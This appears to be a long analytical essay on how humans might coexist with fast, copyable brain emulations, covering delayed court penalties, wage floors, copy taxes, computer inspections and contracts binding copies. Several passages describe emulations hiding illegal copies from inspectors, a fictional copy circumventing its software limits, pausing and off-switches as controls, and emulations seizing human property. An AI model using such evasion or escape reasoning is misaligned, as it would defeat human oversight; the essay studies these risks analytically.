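In Salib and Goldstein's contract example, an honest trader gets 3, while a cheat gets 5 but loses 3 of it in a lawsuit. The lawsuit deters cheating only if the cheat, after discounting the loss for delay, still gives it at least two-thirds of its full weight. A judgment almost eight years away would still deter a human, but the emulation would be deterred only by a judgment within three calendar days.

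Courts could try to make up for delay with larger fines. To deter a $1,000 fraud, a fine collected after 30 days would have to be about $68,000, and after 90 days about $308 million. An emulation on a subsistence wage couldn't pay either. Delay also hurts honest emulations. If a human customer cheats one out of $1,000 and the court awards the money 90 days later, the award is worth about a third of a cent to the emulation on the day of the fraud. The right to sue in such a slow court gives the emulation almost no reason to keep the peace.

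Notice periods have a similar problem. If a human supplier must give 90 days' notice before cutting off an emulation that breaks its word, the threat would hardly deter the emulation. If the emulation must give 90 days' notice before quitting, it has to keep working for what it experiences as more than two of Hanson's century-long careers. Measuring notice in the emulation's own time would be no better for the human, who would have a little over two hours to find a replacement.

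An emulation serving a ten-year prison sentence at full speed would experience 10,000 years. If it discounts the future at 5 per cent per subjective year, half the deterrent effect of an endless sentence comes from the first five calendar days, and 98.5 per cent from the first thirty. A ten-year sentence therefore deters barely more than a one-month sentence does, despite lasting about 120 times as long. The prison could instead run the prisoner at human speed, so that the sentence felt like ten years, but the emulations the prisoner knew would live through 10,000 years in that time if they kept running at full speed.

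### Longer patience and faster penalties

The 5 per cent discount rate may be far too high for emulations. It suits creatures who expect to die within decades, but emulations can restore themselves from saved copies. A copy family that protected its reputation for thousands of subjective years would probably get cheaper loans, and so make more copies, than one that sacrificed its reputation for a quick gain. At a discount rate of 0.1 per cent per subjective year, a penalty delayed by about 250 calendar days would keep half its weight, and one delayed by 90 days would keep 78 per cent. But selection could also favour emulations that don't mind being switched off, which would make court penalties a weaker deterrent.

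Interest rates might affect how well a delayed fine deters emulations more than temperament does. If investments doubled every month along with Hanson's emulation economy, anyone who owed a dollar in 90 days could cover it by investing about 13 cents now. An emulation with savings, like a human investor, would therefore value the fine at about an eighth of its face value, however impatient it was by nature. Courts could offset this discount by charging interest at the market rate from the day of the breach, but that wouldn't deter an emulation with no savings to lose.

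Penalties can also be automatic. The emulation could leave a deposit with a program that pays the victim as soon as the emulation misses a payment. Even at the 5 per cent discount rate, the emulation would give a loss that follows within an hour more than 99 per cent of its full weight. Automatic penalties should work for loans and simple sales, where software can check what happened. They wouldn't work for a claim that Vera gave careless legal advice, because that needs a judge, who would have to run at roughly Vera's speed to keep up with her.

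Filan (2025), in *Peter Salib on AI Rights for Human Safety*, suggested that reputation might be the main reason people keep agreements, since suing often costs more than the goods are worth. Salib agreed that reputation matters a good deal, but thought it worked best in small groups whose members deal with each other repeatedly, and that large economies of strangers also need law. Copy families could make reputation work among many more emulations, because a lender who knows one member knows something about all of them. But a family that is about to retire or change trades has less reason to protect its reputation.

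A court could also pause an accused emulation until the verdict. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) points out that an AI system could go offline for a time without permanent harm. If a court paused the emulation immediately upon arrest and took 90 days to decide, the verdict would seem to the emulation to come moments after the arrest, so the delay would not weaken the penalty. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that legal rights are compatible with a power to shut systems down, because courts already settle conflicts between one person's rights and another's.

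Pausing would be hard on the innocent, though. An emulation cleared after 90 days would find that its colleagues had retired and its trade had changed. Someone would also have to pause an emulation before it could hide copies of itself, and one day's warning would give a fast emulation plenty of time to do that. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, argues that threatening an AI works only if its makers have a permanent advantage over it in information and physical power.

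### What humans would have left to sell

The scheme depends on trade having no foreseeable end. If both sides know which sale will be the last, neither has any future business to protect in that round. Each then expects the other to attack, so neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Salib told Filan that if the end is near and predictable, the war probably starts now. He thought it would be enough for both sides to believe that trade might go on indefinitely. Filan asked whether people should then avoid investigating when trade will end. Emulations would find it hard to avoid the question, since some would be copied from people who had read Hanson's forecasts about human wages.

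Salib and Goldstein's main reason for hope is comparative advantage. Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, could do her own tax return in half an hour. Betty, an accountant, would take an hour and charge $300. Alice still hires Betty, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. Similarly, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to look after its servers while it did something more valuable.

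Copying undermines this example. An emulated Alice doesn't have to give up any fees, because another copy of her can do the return. If the copy costs $5,000 a year to run, as Vera did, and works 2,000 hours, half an hour of its time costs $1.25. Betty needs an hour to do the same work, so she can charge at most $1.25 an hour, or $2,500 a year. Ana and Ben, the humans in the earlier example, each spent $36,000 a year on living. Comparative advantage still implies that Alice would hire Betty at some wage, but that wage could be too low for Betty to survive on.

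Salib and Goldstein recognise that AI systems can copy themselves, and expect computer chips or energy to be the limit instead of time. Humans are in trouble if energy is scarce, because they need it too, but they may still be worth hiring if the scarce resource is chips, which they don't run on. If a chip shortage raised the cost of running Alice's copy to $100,000 a year, Betty could earn up to $50,000 and live on it. But that price would encourage manufacturers to build more chips, and Hanson's monthly doubling assumes they can.

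Salib accepted in the interview that human wages could fall below subsistence. *on comparative advantage and agi* compares humans to horses, which people still keep, mostly for entertainment, but in far smaller numbers than before cars. Filan added that explaining a job to a human might cost more than the job was worth. Emulations would at least share our language and habits of thought, but a fast one would wait eleven subjective months for a human to finish an eight-hour shift. Some emulations might pay extra for human work out of affection for the life they remember, if they had money left after paying for hardware.

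Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, are more hopeful about the long run. They argue that people who predict permanent disaster underestimate the institutions that have brought liberal societies through earlier predicted crises. However, those earlier crises unfolded at human speed.

Humans would still own land, minerals and shares. Salib and Goldstein note that trade in resources keeps the peace only until the resources have changed hands. Leasing land instead of selling it would keep the payments coming, much as investment income supports Hanson's human retirees. But a tenant strong enough to seize the land could stop paying rent. Once human labour is worth nothing, emulations in this model have reason to prefer peace to seizure mainly because they would suffer losses in a fight.

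Salib and Goldstein give an example in which war destroys 20 per cent of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning the rest. Each expects 40 per cent from fighting, so both prefer any peaceful division that gives each side more than 40 per cent. If the emulations' chance of winning rose to 90 per cent, they would expect 72 per cent and humans 8 per cent. Both sides could still do better through peace than war, but only if humans received between 8 and 28 per cent.

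To keep conflict unattractive, Salib and Goldstein suggest a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency. They expect this to hurt AI systems much more than people, who do most of their computing on ordinary hardware. The difference would be smaller in an emulation economy. Ana's retirement fund is invested in the firms that make and use those chips, so using the system would destroy her income too.

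## Wage floors, copying limits and taxes

Humans who hope to trade with emulations need their own labour to be worth something, but copying emulations pushes wages toward the cost of running a machine. A government might try to keep wages up by setting a minimum wage for emulations or limiting how many copies they make. The fullest debate about such laws took place on a mailing list in March and April 2006. The bioethicist James Hughes had written in a book that Hanson's 1994 forecast was a "dismal, elitist utopia", and Hanson wrote in to object. Their exchange was published the following year as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

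### Hughes's labour laws

Hughes wanted governments to control how often emulations copy themselves. He argued that a right to reproduce has to be weighed against other rights, and that people who don't yet exist have no rights. For emulations already running, he proposed a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that each emulation spend at least 30 per cent of its processing on unpaid personal enrichment. He also wanted redistribution from rich to poor, perhaps through a basic income, and strong action to slow the transition if output began doubling every couple of weeks.

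Hanson replied that wages can stay far above running costs only if most of the emulations who could exist are never created. In Vera's market, clients spend $10.1 million a year on contract lawyers, which would employ 202 lawyers at a wage floor of $50,000 and 1,683 without the floor. Hughes accepted the point and compared it to laws that sent children to school instead of the factory, which made children expensive and gave parents less reason to have them. The two men disagreed about whether it matters that the other 1,481 lawyers would never exist. Hanson thinks it is good to create a life worth living, so he counts their absence against the wage floor, though he said this need not be decisive.

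Limits on working hours suit emulations badly. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective week lasts about ten minutes and 50 hours of work takes three. *The Age of Em* also predicts that short-lived copies will do most of the work. An emulation makes these copies at the start of a workday, and they end or retire by its close, so none would reach 50 hours. Many of their tasks take a subjective hour. In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Shulman describes an employer who saves a worker's state when it is freshest, runs a copy for one short task, deletes it and starts another, which might multiply output severalfold. A cap on hours would give employers another reason to use short-lived copies. Hughes's 30 per cent rule is harder to avoid because it applies to processing, though 18 minutes of personal enrichment may not mean much to a copy that exists for an hour.

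### Who counts as poor

Hughes wanted to redistribute money from rich to poor, whatever kind of mind they were. Hanson repeatedly asked him who the poor would be, since people in a world with emulations could be human or emulated, rich or poor, and copied rarely or often.

Whether a redistributive tax takes money from Ben or gives it to him depends on what the tax office measures. By the second month of the transition, his wage has halved to $2,000 a month. At that rate he earns $24,000 a year, about four times as much as one of Vera's copies, but he needs $36,000 to live and the copy needs $5,000. Ben owes the copy money if the tax office looks only at income, but the copy owes him money if the office also allows for the cost of living. If it counts copy families instead of individuals, Vera's family takes in $10.1 million a year and is far richer than he is.

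In *Em Redistribution*, a post written as he was finishing his book, Hanson predicted that a system that simply included humans would on balance move money from them to emulations. A system that allowed for humans' higher living costs might encourage or even require anyone who asked for help to become an emulation. In 2006 he had already said that humans have a much weaker claim to extra help if they turn down the chance to become cheaper to support. Hughes agreed that their case would be weak, though he worried about a politics that treated everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. Ben should find this agreement alarming, because Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain, and Ben might have to give up his biological life to receive welfare.

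A basic income also gives emulations a reason to copy themselves. Suppose a government shares $36 million a year equally among 1,000 humans, so that each gets the $36,000 Ben needs. It then admits emulations, which cost $1 a year to run. Once 999,000 of them have joined, everyone gets $36. An emulation can live on that and pay for 35 copies, each with its own claim, so copying can continue until 36 million claimants get $1 each. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, conclude that a universal basic income would require limits on reproduction in the short run, whereas the problem would take much longer to arise among humans. The government could pay only biological humans, but that would draw the kind of line between humans and emulations that makes a later confiscation easier to organise.

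### The employer who hires himself

Hanson's main objection was about enforcement. He imagined an emulation named John Smith who wants to start a business that needs 10,000 workers. The hardware for each worker costs $1 a year, but the law sets the wage at $100. If John obeys the law, his workers cost him $1,000,000 a year. If he instead makes 10,000 copies of himself and pays only for their hardware, they cost $10,000 a year. He would come out ahead as long as he spent less than $990,000 a year on hiding the computers.

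Labour inspectors today get much of their information from workers who feel cheated. John's copies are unlikely to complain, because they remember deciding that the plan was a good idea and don't want the authorities to shut the business down. The lawful workers he didn't hire and the competitors he undercuts lose out, but they can't see inside his computers. His copies might eventually change their minds, since at 1,000 times human speed they would live through 27 years in ten days. John could prevent that by replacing each copy with a fresh one after a day's work. Bostrom and Shulman don't think consent is enough to protect digital minds, partly because an unusually compliant person could copy himself into an enormous exploited underclass.

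High legal wages would also make it more profitable to steal emulations and force them to work, whereas Hanson argues that slavery gains little when wages are at subsistence. In *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, a post on Overcoming Bias, he cites the economist Paul Krugman's account of serfdom. Krugman says serfdom had withered away by 1300, when most Europeans lived near subsistence. In Russia it arose mainly in the sixteenth century, when gunpowder opened the steppe to settlement and competition for scarce labour would have pushed wages up. Hanson fears that a wage floor would create the same incentive to enslave workers. If an emulation costs $10 a year to run and a legal worker earns $100, a stolen copy working in a hidden computer saves its captor $90 a year. He would therefore let wages fall to near subsistence. The comparison is imperfect, because Russian landowners had the state's support,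 while people who stole emulations would be hiding from the state.

Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation holding wages at more than ten times their unregulated level. If he is right, a wage floor can protect human workers only while emulations are expensive. Ben needs $36,000, which is six times the unregulated wage of $6,000 in Vera's market, so a floor at that level might be enforceable. It would no longer be enforceable if the unregulated wage fell below $3,600. In Hanson's example, an emulation would work for $1 a year, so the highest enforceable floor would be $10. Even an enforceable floor would only stop emulations from undercutting Ben, and an employer might still prefer an emulation at the same wage.

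### Watching every computer

To catch John, Hanson said, inspectors might have to check every computer that could run an emulation at close to the efficiency of purpose-built hardware. They could also estimate how many people each product or service took to make, and investigate firms that reported too few. But headcounts are unreliable when emulations can run at different speeds. For work that one mind can do in sequence, John could run a single copy at 10,000 times human speed, spend about $10,000 on hardware and pay one legal wage of $100. To close that loophole, the law would have to set a wage per subjective hour, and inspectors would need to know how fast every worker was running.

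Hughes thought technology would make this kind of enforcement affordable. He drove above the speed limit every day but had gotten only two tickets in ten years, because catching every speeder would take about ten times as many traffic police. If every car carried a GPS tracker, the state could fine all speeders automatically, and voters could choose between raising the limit and collecting the fines. He wanted the public to make a similar choice about emulations once surveillance became cheap. He admitted that democracies could choose badly, citing the American response to terrorism, which he thought had wasted money and liberty.

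An illegal copy is harder to spot than a speeding car on a public road, because from the outside it can look like any other computation. John's computers wouldn't stand out physically either. *The Age of Em* estimates that emulations spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware. John would therefore spend roughly $5,000 a year on power and cooling, about what a few households spend on electricity. If each copy cost $5,000 a year to run, as Vera's did, he would need $50 million worth of computing a year, which would be much harder to hide. Inspectors would therefore have the best chance of finding illegal copies early on, and would lose that chance as hardware got cheaper.

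Governments may need to inspect computers anyway. Bostrom and Shulman argue that society must be able to govern any hardware that can house digital minds, including private machines, because someone could imprison, mistreat or murder a mind there unnoticed. Inspectors already looking for such abuse could check wages with little extra work, which considerably strengthens Hughes's case. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that cryptography might make some things easier to hide. If Hanson is right about slavery, fewer minds would be imprisoned if governments let wages fall.

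### One free wage zone

John could also move his computers abroad. If one country let emulations work for any wage, firms could run their copies there and sell to everyone else. Hanson said preventing such "free wage zones" would require global governance, and Hughes answered, "Here we agree." Hughes had already told another participant, who wanted separate domains for humans and uploads, that this would require a legitimate and accountable global authority.

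Shulman argues that a country might struggle to keep strict rules while others relax theirs. If economies double within weeks, a country that gains an advantage in productivity or growth can quickly acquire most of the world's economic and military power. Other governments might drop their rules to keep up. If they didn't, the less regulated country could spread its values as it grew, by force if necessary.

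The table follows five countries that start the year with the same output. The effects on growth are invented, except that the unregulated country doubles its output every month, as in Hanson's forecast, and the country that bans emulations grows as fast as today's world economy. The 30 per cent rule slows growth by 30 per cent, assuming growth is proportional to the work each machine does.

| Policy | Doubling time | Output after a year (start = 1) |
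|---|---|---|
| No regulation | 1 month | 4,096 |
| Tax that slows growth by a tenth | 1.1 months | 1,783 |
| 30% of processing reserved | 1.4 months | 338 |
| Copying limit that halves growth | 2 months | 64 |
| Ban on emulations | 15 years | 1.05 |

Suppose a country that limits copying doubles its output every two months, while an unregulated neighbour that starts at the same size doubles every month. After a year, the first country's economy would have grown 64-fold, which is extraordinary by past standards, but its neighbour's would be 64 times larger. Even a small country could outgrow the others this way. If it began with 1 per cent of world output and doubled every month while all the others doubled every two months, it would overtake the rest of the world combined in a little over thirteen months.

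These figures depend on regulation slowing growth throughout the year. If a law halved output once but didn't change the growth rate, the regulated country would stay one month behind its neighbour. A limit on copying would probably slow growth itself, because *The Age of Em* attributes much of the fast growth to factories that can make workers as quickly as they make other equipment. The race also depends on Hanson's growth forecast, which Caplan rejects at Econlib. If an unregulated country doubled its output every 15 years and a regulated one every 30, the gap after a year would be about 2 per cent, and governments would have decades to negotiate.

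Human investors would make the race harder to stop. Ana lives on a fund, and the fund would grow fastest in the country with the fewest rules. If she and others like her moved their money there, the strict countries would grow even more slowly. Ben, who lives on wages, needs the strict rules to survive. Ana's savings would also depend on the courts of a country with few limits on emulations.

Shulman thinks the lax country might also be more willing to fight. He imagines two powers, each able to destroy the other in a surprise attack but sure to lose 90 per cent of its inhabitants in the retaliation. That would be a disaster for people who care about their own survival, but a superorganism, whose members accept deletion as part of ordinary work, could replace its losses by building new hardware from the spoils and filling it with copies. He expects competition to favour such groups unless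 the world forms a singleton, a single highest authority able to prevent threats to its rule. Hughes also arrived at a singleton in his closing remarks, though he doubted that the public would want to live under one that was despotic or run by a super-intelligent machine.

### Taxing copies

Hanson proposed that politicians who felt they had to act should tax emulations and copies and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. Total wealth would grow more slowly than with no tax, but faster than with no emulations. He thought a ban would only delay the transition until some other country went ahead, and that the delay would make the transition more sudden and more unequal. Hardware would keep improving in the meantime, so the first emulations could run fast and multiply cheaply from the start. Hanson argued that billions of copies of a few dozen people might then take almost all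 the jobs before anybody else had a chance.

Suppose the government taxes each copy in Vera's market $1,000 a year. Vera still won't make a copy that keeps less than $6,000, so copying stops when the wage falls to about $7,000. At that wage, the clients' $10.1 million pays for 1,442 lawyers instead of 1,683. The tax raises $1.44 million, enough to support 40 people like Ben.

Hanson noted that, if each copy is counted separately, this is a tax on the poor for the benefit of the relatively rich. Each of Vera's copies would pay $1,000 out of about $7,000 to help give Ben $36,000. But his own model implies that the tax leaves the copies who pay it no worse off, because Vera's minimum sets their take-home pay either way. The burden falls on clients, who get fewer lawyers for their money, and on the 241 copies that Vera never makes. Hanson and Hughes disagreed about whether those 241 have lost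 anything.

A modest tax is also less tempting to evade than a high wage floor. If John owed $1 a year for each of his 10,000 copies, hiding them would save him $10,000, compared with $990,000 under the wage law. But at that rate, it would take the tax on 36,000 copies to support one Ben. The tax would have to apply to running time, since a charge for each copy made would fall mostly on emulations that make copies for an hour's work. A government might collect the tax from makers of chips that can run emulations, which would cover hidden copies without inspecting computers. But people who use those chips for ordinary computing would then pay too, and chips bought abroad would go untaxed.

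Passing the tax could be harder than collecting it. Hanson warned in 1994 that political systems often fail to compensate losers even when everyone could gain. In *Em Redistribution*, he notes that big rises in top tax rates over the past two centuries have mostly followed wars in which more than 2 per cent of the population served. The top American rate, for example, rose from 15 to 67 per cent in 1917. Once he accounts for war, he finds no link between top tax rates and a country's wealth, its democracy or the politics of its rulers. If emulations behave the same way, Ben can't count on high taxes in peacetime.

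### Selection under the rules

Hanson told Hughes that limiting the total number of emulations would not prevent selection unless governments also severely limited the number of copies of each individual. Hughes accused him of treating natural selection as inevitable. He argued that if competition favours minds that will work for low wages, society can change what it rewards and encourage other traits.

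A limit on total numbers would not be enough. Suppose the government allows only 1,000 emulated contract lawyers and auctions the permits each year. With clients still spending $10.1 million, each lawyer earns $10,100. Vera needs $6,000 for each copy, so she can bid up to $4,100 for a permit. Tomas, who will accept $5,200, can bid up to $4,900 and win them all. The limit has nearly doubled the wage, but the profession still fills up with copies of whoever will accept the lowest pay. A cap of ten lawyers per original would prevent this, provided a hundred different people were willing to be scanned. Hanson has remained sceptical of such plans, and in a later post, *Don't Enslave Digital Minds*, he finds it odd that people who want strict limits on reproduction expect governments to manage those limits.

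The science-fiction writer David Brin, whose comments Hanson and Hughes printed with their debate, thought that both men had a point. He was open to rules that would make the emulations' world kinder than nature, but he doubted that the emulations would welcome limits on copying. He compared their world to the early seas, where organisms filled every niche as fast as they could, and said that forcing birth control on plankton is "NOT likely to be appreciated by the plankton". He thought that minds descended from the most prolific copiers would consider copying moral and the humans who stopped it immoral. In his view, rules could succeed only if their makers first admitted how hard the problem was. He suggested that a tax on rapid reproduction, or a more complicated and slightly dangerous environment in which a careful upbringing was an advantage, might favour families that invest heavily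 in a few copies.

Selection can also favor emulations that are willing to break the rules. If John sells at the same prices as his lawful competitors, who only break even, he makes up to $990,000 a year, enough to run another 990,000 copies of himself if he can find work for them. Suppose ten people like John each start with 10,000 hidden copies, and inspectors catch nine of them before they can expand. The tenth could have a million copies after a year, ten times as many as all ten had at the start, and all of them would remember deciding to break the law.

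## Contracts signed before a copy exists

The shared memory that keeps John's copies loyal to his scheme could also benefit humans. If an emulation promises to leave human property alone and then copies itself, every copy will remember the promise and the reasons for it.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson says he thinks property, contracts and trade could secure most of the gains that Shulman expects from superorganisms, and more cheaply. Before copying itself, an emulation would agree to the terms of the copy's life. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to run. He compares this to the starvation farmers have long faced if they couldn't get enough food from their land. He expects some selection for people who accept such deals peacefully, but much less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism.

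A contract for one of Vera's copies might provide a $5,000 loan for the copy's first year of hardware, require it to do legal work until it had repaid the loan, and set a date for it to stop. Humans would want more terms, such as a duty to leave Ana's fund alone, insurance against harm, or a promise to leave Earth one day. The end date makes those duties harder to enforce, because a copy about to be deleted has nothing of its own left to lose. A copy has a reason to behave until the end only if it expects to retire instead, or if it cares about relatives who will still need credit.

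### Loans to a family

In 1994 Hanson suggested that a copy family might borrow as a whole. Suppose a lender advances $5,000 to each of 1,000 copies of Vera, and ten of them fail to repay. If the family has promised to cover its members' debts, the other 990 owe an extra $50,000 between them, or about $51 each. The lender doesn't need to work out which copies are reliable. The family knows Vera better than any bank does, and it has a reason to find out what went wrong with the ten.

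Hanson's idea of holding all copies responsible for one copy's crimes would work in much the same way. If a copy of Vera robs Ana, Ana may be unable to tell which copy did it, but she would only have to show that one of them did. If the copies were insured against the fines, each would pay a fixed premium whatever the others did.

However, a shared penalty deters each copy less. A copy that steals $5,000 and leaves a thousand relatives to repay it loses only $5. The family would need to discipline its own members, and an insurer could encourage this by raising everyone's premium after a claim. Insurance also works badly when the whole family defaults at once. If new software replaced contract lawyers, all 1,000 copies might default in the same week, and only an insurer that covered many families in different trades could pay.

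The family must also control who makes copies. Otherwise a thief could make a thousand copies of Vera, run up debts in their names and leave the rest of the family to pay them.

### LoadBear's terms

The most detailed draft of such a contract is in a work of fiction, *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a mock user manual that a writer known as DataPacRat posted online in 2015. The story is set in 2040. LoadBear died in 2028, and his frozen brain was scanned in 2037. His running copies now let anyone download and run a new copy of him for free, on certain conditions.

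Under the first condition, the person who starts a copy may charge it for its hardware and power, but the debt must be reasonable, and the copy must either have a reasonable chance of paying it off or go free. The manual doesn't say how much debt is reasonable, but we can estimate a limit from its prices. Renting hardware and power costs about $7,000 a year, or $1.60 for each hour LoadBear works, since he works half the time. The author's notes advise freed copies to charge at least $2 an hour. A copy earning $2 an hour has about $1,750 a year left over, so at 10 per cent interest it could never pay off a debt of more than about $17,500. If competition pushed its pay down to $1.60, it would have nothing left to pay off any debt.

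Other clauses protect the copy's mind. Its owner may not torture it, and may edit it only with its permission or after a recognised third party confirms that the edit is necessary. Rolling the copy back to an earlier save counts as close to killing it, so the owner needs its consent in advance. Consent given while drunk is invalid. The owner may run the copy slowly. An owner who no longer wants the copy should pause it and store the file, or find somebody else to do so. While the copy is paused, its debt should stop earning interest.

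The contract's other terms depend on the copy's right to contact outsiders. The owner must give the copy uncensored access to at least one of seven outside bodies, which include the Canadian government and a network run by other LoadBears. Without this access, the copy can't check that the owner is keeping to the terms, so it considers itself free and will probably look for another server. An owner who secretly breaks the contract loses the copy's cooperation and must eventually delete it to keep the secret, which could lead to a murder charge in some countries.

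LoadBear has his own reasons to comply. In the short run, his owner can slow him down or delete him. He also wants at least one copy of himself to survive indefinitely, and thinks a record of keeping his word will help in the long run. Even so, about 7 per cent of the known copies (182 of 2,569) have stopped reporting to the network.

The manual describes a fast copy that lost its connection to the outside world. It kept doing its assigned work for thirty subjective years, then looked for a way around its software limits and found one, and an outer layer of security shut it down. At 1,000 times human speed, thirty years pass in eleven days, so a contract that had worked for decades from the copy's point of view could fail before anyone restored the connection.

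Most of the clauses protect LoadBear from humans. In return he offers work, repayment and a pledge, made before he died, to try not to infringe the rights of others. But if a government treats him badly enough, he may decide that it has declared war on him. He also accepts that an emulation that can't afford to run both itself and him won't sacrifice itself for "a mere contract". Humans should expect some copies to take the same view of their own promises when their survival is at stake.

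The way LoadBear signs also has a flaw. The file that people download holds his memories up to his death, but his copies agreed to the terms later. A new LoadBear therefore doesn't remember agreeing, and has to learn from a prepared script that the contract is in force. His older copies are predicting, perhaps correctly, that he will accept it. Vera could avoid this by signing before she saves her state.

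### Whether the copy is bound

Suppose Vera signs a contract and then copies herself, and the copy refuses to do the work. Members of the Extropians mailing list discussed cases like this in October 2002, after Crocker (2002) raised the subject in *The nature of obligation*. Hixson, another member, predicted that lawyers would get rich and asked whether his duplicate would have to fulfil a contract he had signed.

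The argument for holding the copy to the contract is that it remembers nine o'clock exactly as Vera does and woke up with the same intention to keep her word. If those things tie Vera to her promise, they should tie the copy too. Fabulich argued on the list that a duplicate has the same special relationship to the past self who made a promise as the original person does. A reply to Crocker accepted that someone could make a contract with a twin before creating him, because the creator would know everything the twin was going to know and share the twin's motives.

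If copying cancelled obligations, a debtor could escape them by making a copy and deleting the original. *Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (2020) makes a similar point about crime. It argues that criminal punishment is a serious problem for theories of identity that deny one person can become two, as many philosophers do.

The objection to these contracts is that the copy never agreed to them. *Friendly thoughts on thoughtful friendliness* (2023) describes such cases plainly as one person before the replication and two after it. The second person does all the work, but she couldn't refuse the contract because she didn't exist when Vera signed it. Two commenters on Overcoming Bias argued about this. One said the original had consented "to being copied, not to become a copy", and imagined an original who relaxes on a luxurious island while the copy becomes a drudge. The other replied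 that the original had consented to both, and compared the objection to killing a sleeper because tomorrow's self hasn't agreed to wake up.

Vera differs from the sleeper because she can keep the island and leave the work to her copies. Someone who signs a contract today and does the work tomorrow has a reason to read the terms carefully. Vera would have the same reason if she agreed to draw lots after the copying to decide who gets the island and who works. If she made 1,682 copies, her chance of getting the island would be one in 1,683, so she would probably sign only terms she was willing to live under.

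The philosopher Derek Parfit thought identity mattered less than people suppose. According to *Replication Ethics* (2017), he held that a person who is duplicated is neither of the resulting people, but that the person's relation to each of them contains what matters in ordinary survival. This view could release both Vera and her copy at ten o'clock if only the person who promised is bound, but no lender would accept that. It could also bind both if memory and intention are enough, which would give the lender two debtors for one debt. Courts already let a lender collect the full amount from either of two joint debtors, but only once.

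Ordinary people disagree too. In a study led by the psychologist John Protzko and described by UC Santa Barbara, participants had to say where obligations such as debts go when a mind leaves its body. Some assigned them to the mind, some to the body, and others split them between the two. A jury might therefore struggle to agree about Vera's copy.

### What courts do now

Existing law offers several comparisons, most of them bad for the lender. The copy's contract resembles a contract of adhesion, in which one side writes the terms and the other can only accept or refuse them. In JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* (2021), the legal scholars João Marinotti and Asaf Lubin discuss the television comedy *Upload*, whose hero accepts a company's terms of service while dying on a hospital trolley. They argue that under California law his unequal bargaining position wouldn't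 void the contract unless the terms were also overly harsh or one-sided. They expect him to lose on that second point because the courts in the show don't treat uploads as people. If emulations had the contract rights that Salib and Goldstein propose for AI systems, a court could examine the terms properly, and a contract that trades a lifetime of work for bare running costs might well fail.

American law also limits what a debtor can promise. The Thirteenth Amendment forbids involuntary servitude except as punishment for a crime, and signing a contract doesn't waive that protection. Lonzo Bailey took a $15 advance on a year's farm work in Alabama and left after about a month. State law treated his leaving without repaying as evidence of fraud. The Supreme Court struck that law down in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) because it compelled people to work off debts. A court can usually make a worker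 pay damages for quitting, but it won't order the worker to stay. A copy of Vera that refused to work might therefore owe her lender only $5,000.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson distinguishes between controlling a person's pain, actions and income. A slave owner may control all three, whereas a debtor owes money but mostly chooses where to live and work. Hanson sees little wrong with the debtor's position if people choose it freely. But he reports that about 0.3 per cent of the world's people are enslaved today, mostly through debt bondage. An emulation could easily fall from debt into bondage if its lender also owned the computer it ran on. Hanson notes that copies of a single enslaved emulation could fill a whole sector of the economy, so the harm could be widespread.

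A contract generally can't impose duties on someone who isn't a party to it, but it can give that person rights. Vera and her lender could name Ana, a human, as a beneficiary, and Ana could then sue if Vera broke her promise to respect Ana's property. That right wouldn't help Ana against the copy unless the court regarded the copy as Vera.

Company founders face a similar problem, since they often sign contracts before the company exists. In *Kelner v Baxter* (1866), an English court held the founders of a hotel company personally liable for wine they had ordered before forming the company. American courts often let a new company adopt such a contract, but the founders remain responsible until it does. If courts applied this rule to emulations, Vera would have to pay if a copy refused a contract she had signed for it, so she would be careful about what she signed.

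The author's notes to the LoadBear story describe imaginary rules that differ by country. Finland treats an emulation as a continuation of the person scanned, so the original's promises would presumably carry over. Canada treats each new copy as newly born and makes it wait eighteen years to become an adult. Minors today can cancel most of their contracts, so a lender would do better to start its copies in Finland.

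### One in a million

Even if every copy accepts that it is bound, some may break their word. Suppose Vera makes a million copies, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of breaching the contract. The chance that none breaches it is 0.999999 to the power of one million, or about 37 per cent, so the chance of at least one breach is about 63 per cent. For that chance to fall below 1 per cent, each copy would have to be about a hundred times less likely to breach the contract.

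The copies begin with the same memories and values, so they may not decide independently. In the table, each copy still has a one-in-a-million chance of breach, but the size of the groups that reason alike varies.

| How the million copies decide | Chance of any breach | Copies involved in a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Each separately | 63% | usually 1 or 2 |
| In 1,000 groups of 1,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
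| All alike | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |

Every row has the same average number of breaches, one. An insurer that only has to replace stolen money would prefer the first row, where losses are small and predictable. If a single breach could be catastrophic, such as one copy releasing a dangerous virus, humans are much safer in the last row. But the last row is the most dangerous if the threat is emulations seizing human property together, because a million copies that all reach the same conclusion wouldn't have the trouble coordinating that Hanson's short people would.

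Thinking alike can also make a copy more honest. If a copy of Vera is tempted to cheat a lender and knows that the others will reason exactly as she does, she has to expect them to cheat if she does. Nobody would lend to a Vera again after a million of them defaulted, so she has a reason to repay.

The copies will diverge. Hanson expected an emulation in a million-copy family to try hard to be different from the others, including in its values, much as twins raised together do. As the copies diverge, a mass defection becomes less likely and a few individual breaches become more likely. The copies also have more opportunities to breach their contracts as time passes. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of a breach per subjective year and runs 1,000 times faster than humans, the family lives through a billion subjective years in one calendar year, and humans should expect about a thousand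 breaches.

### When breaking pays

Even a few breaches can matter, because the copies responsible can multiply. An emulation that stops repaying its loan or honouring its duties to humans, like John with his hidden workers, has more money to spend on copies. Suppose one copy in a million does this and goes unpunished. If its descendants double in number every month while the copies that keep their contracts double every two months, the two groups will be equal in size after about forty months. If keeping the contract slows growth by a tenth rather than half, this takes more than sixteen years.

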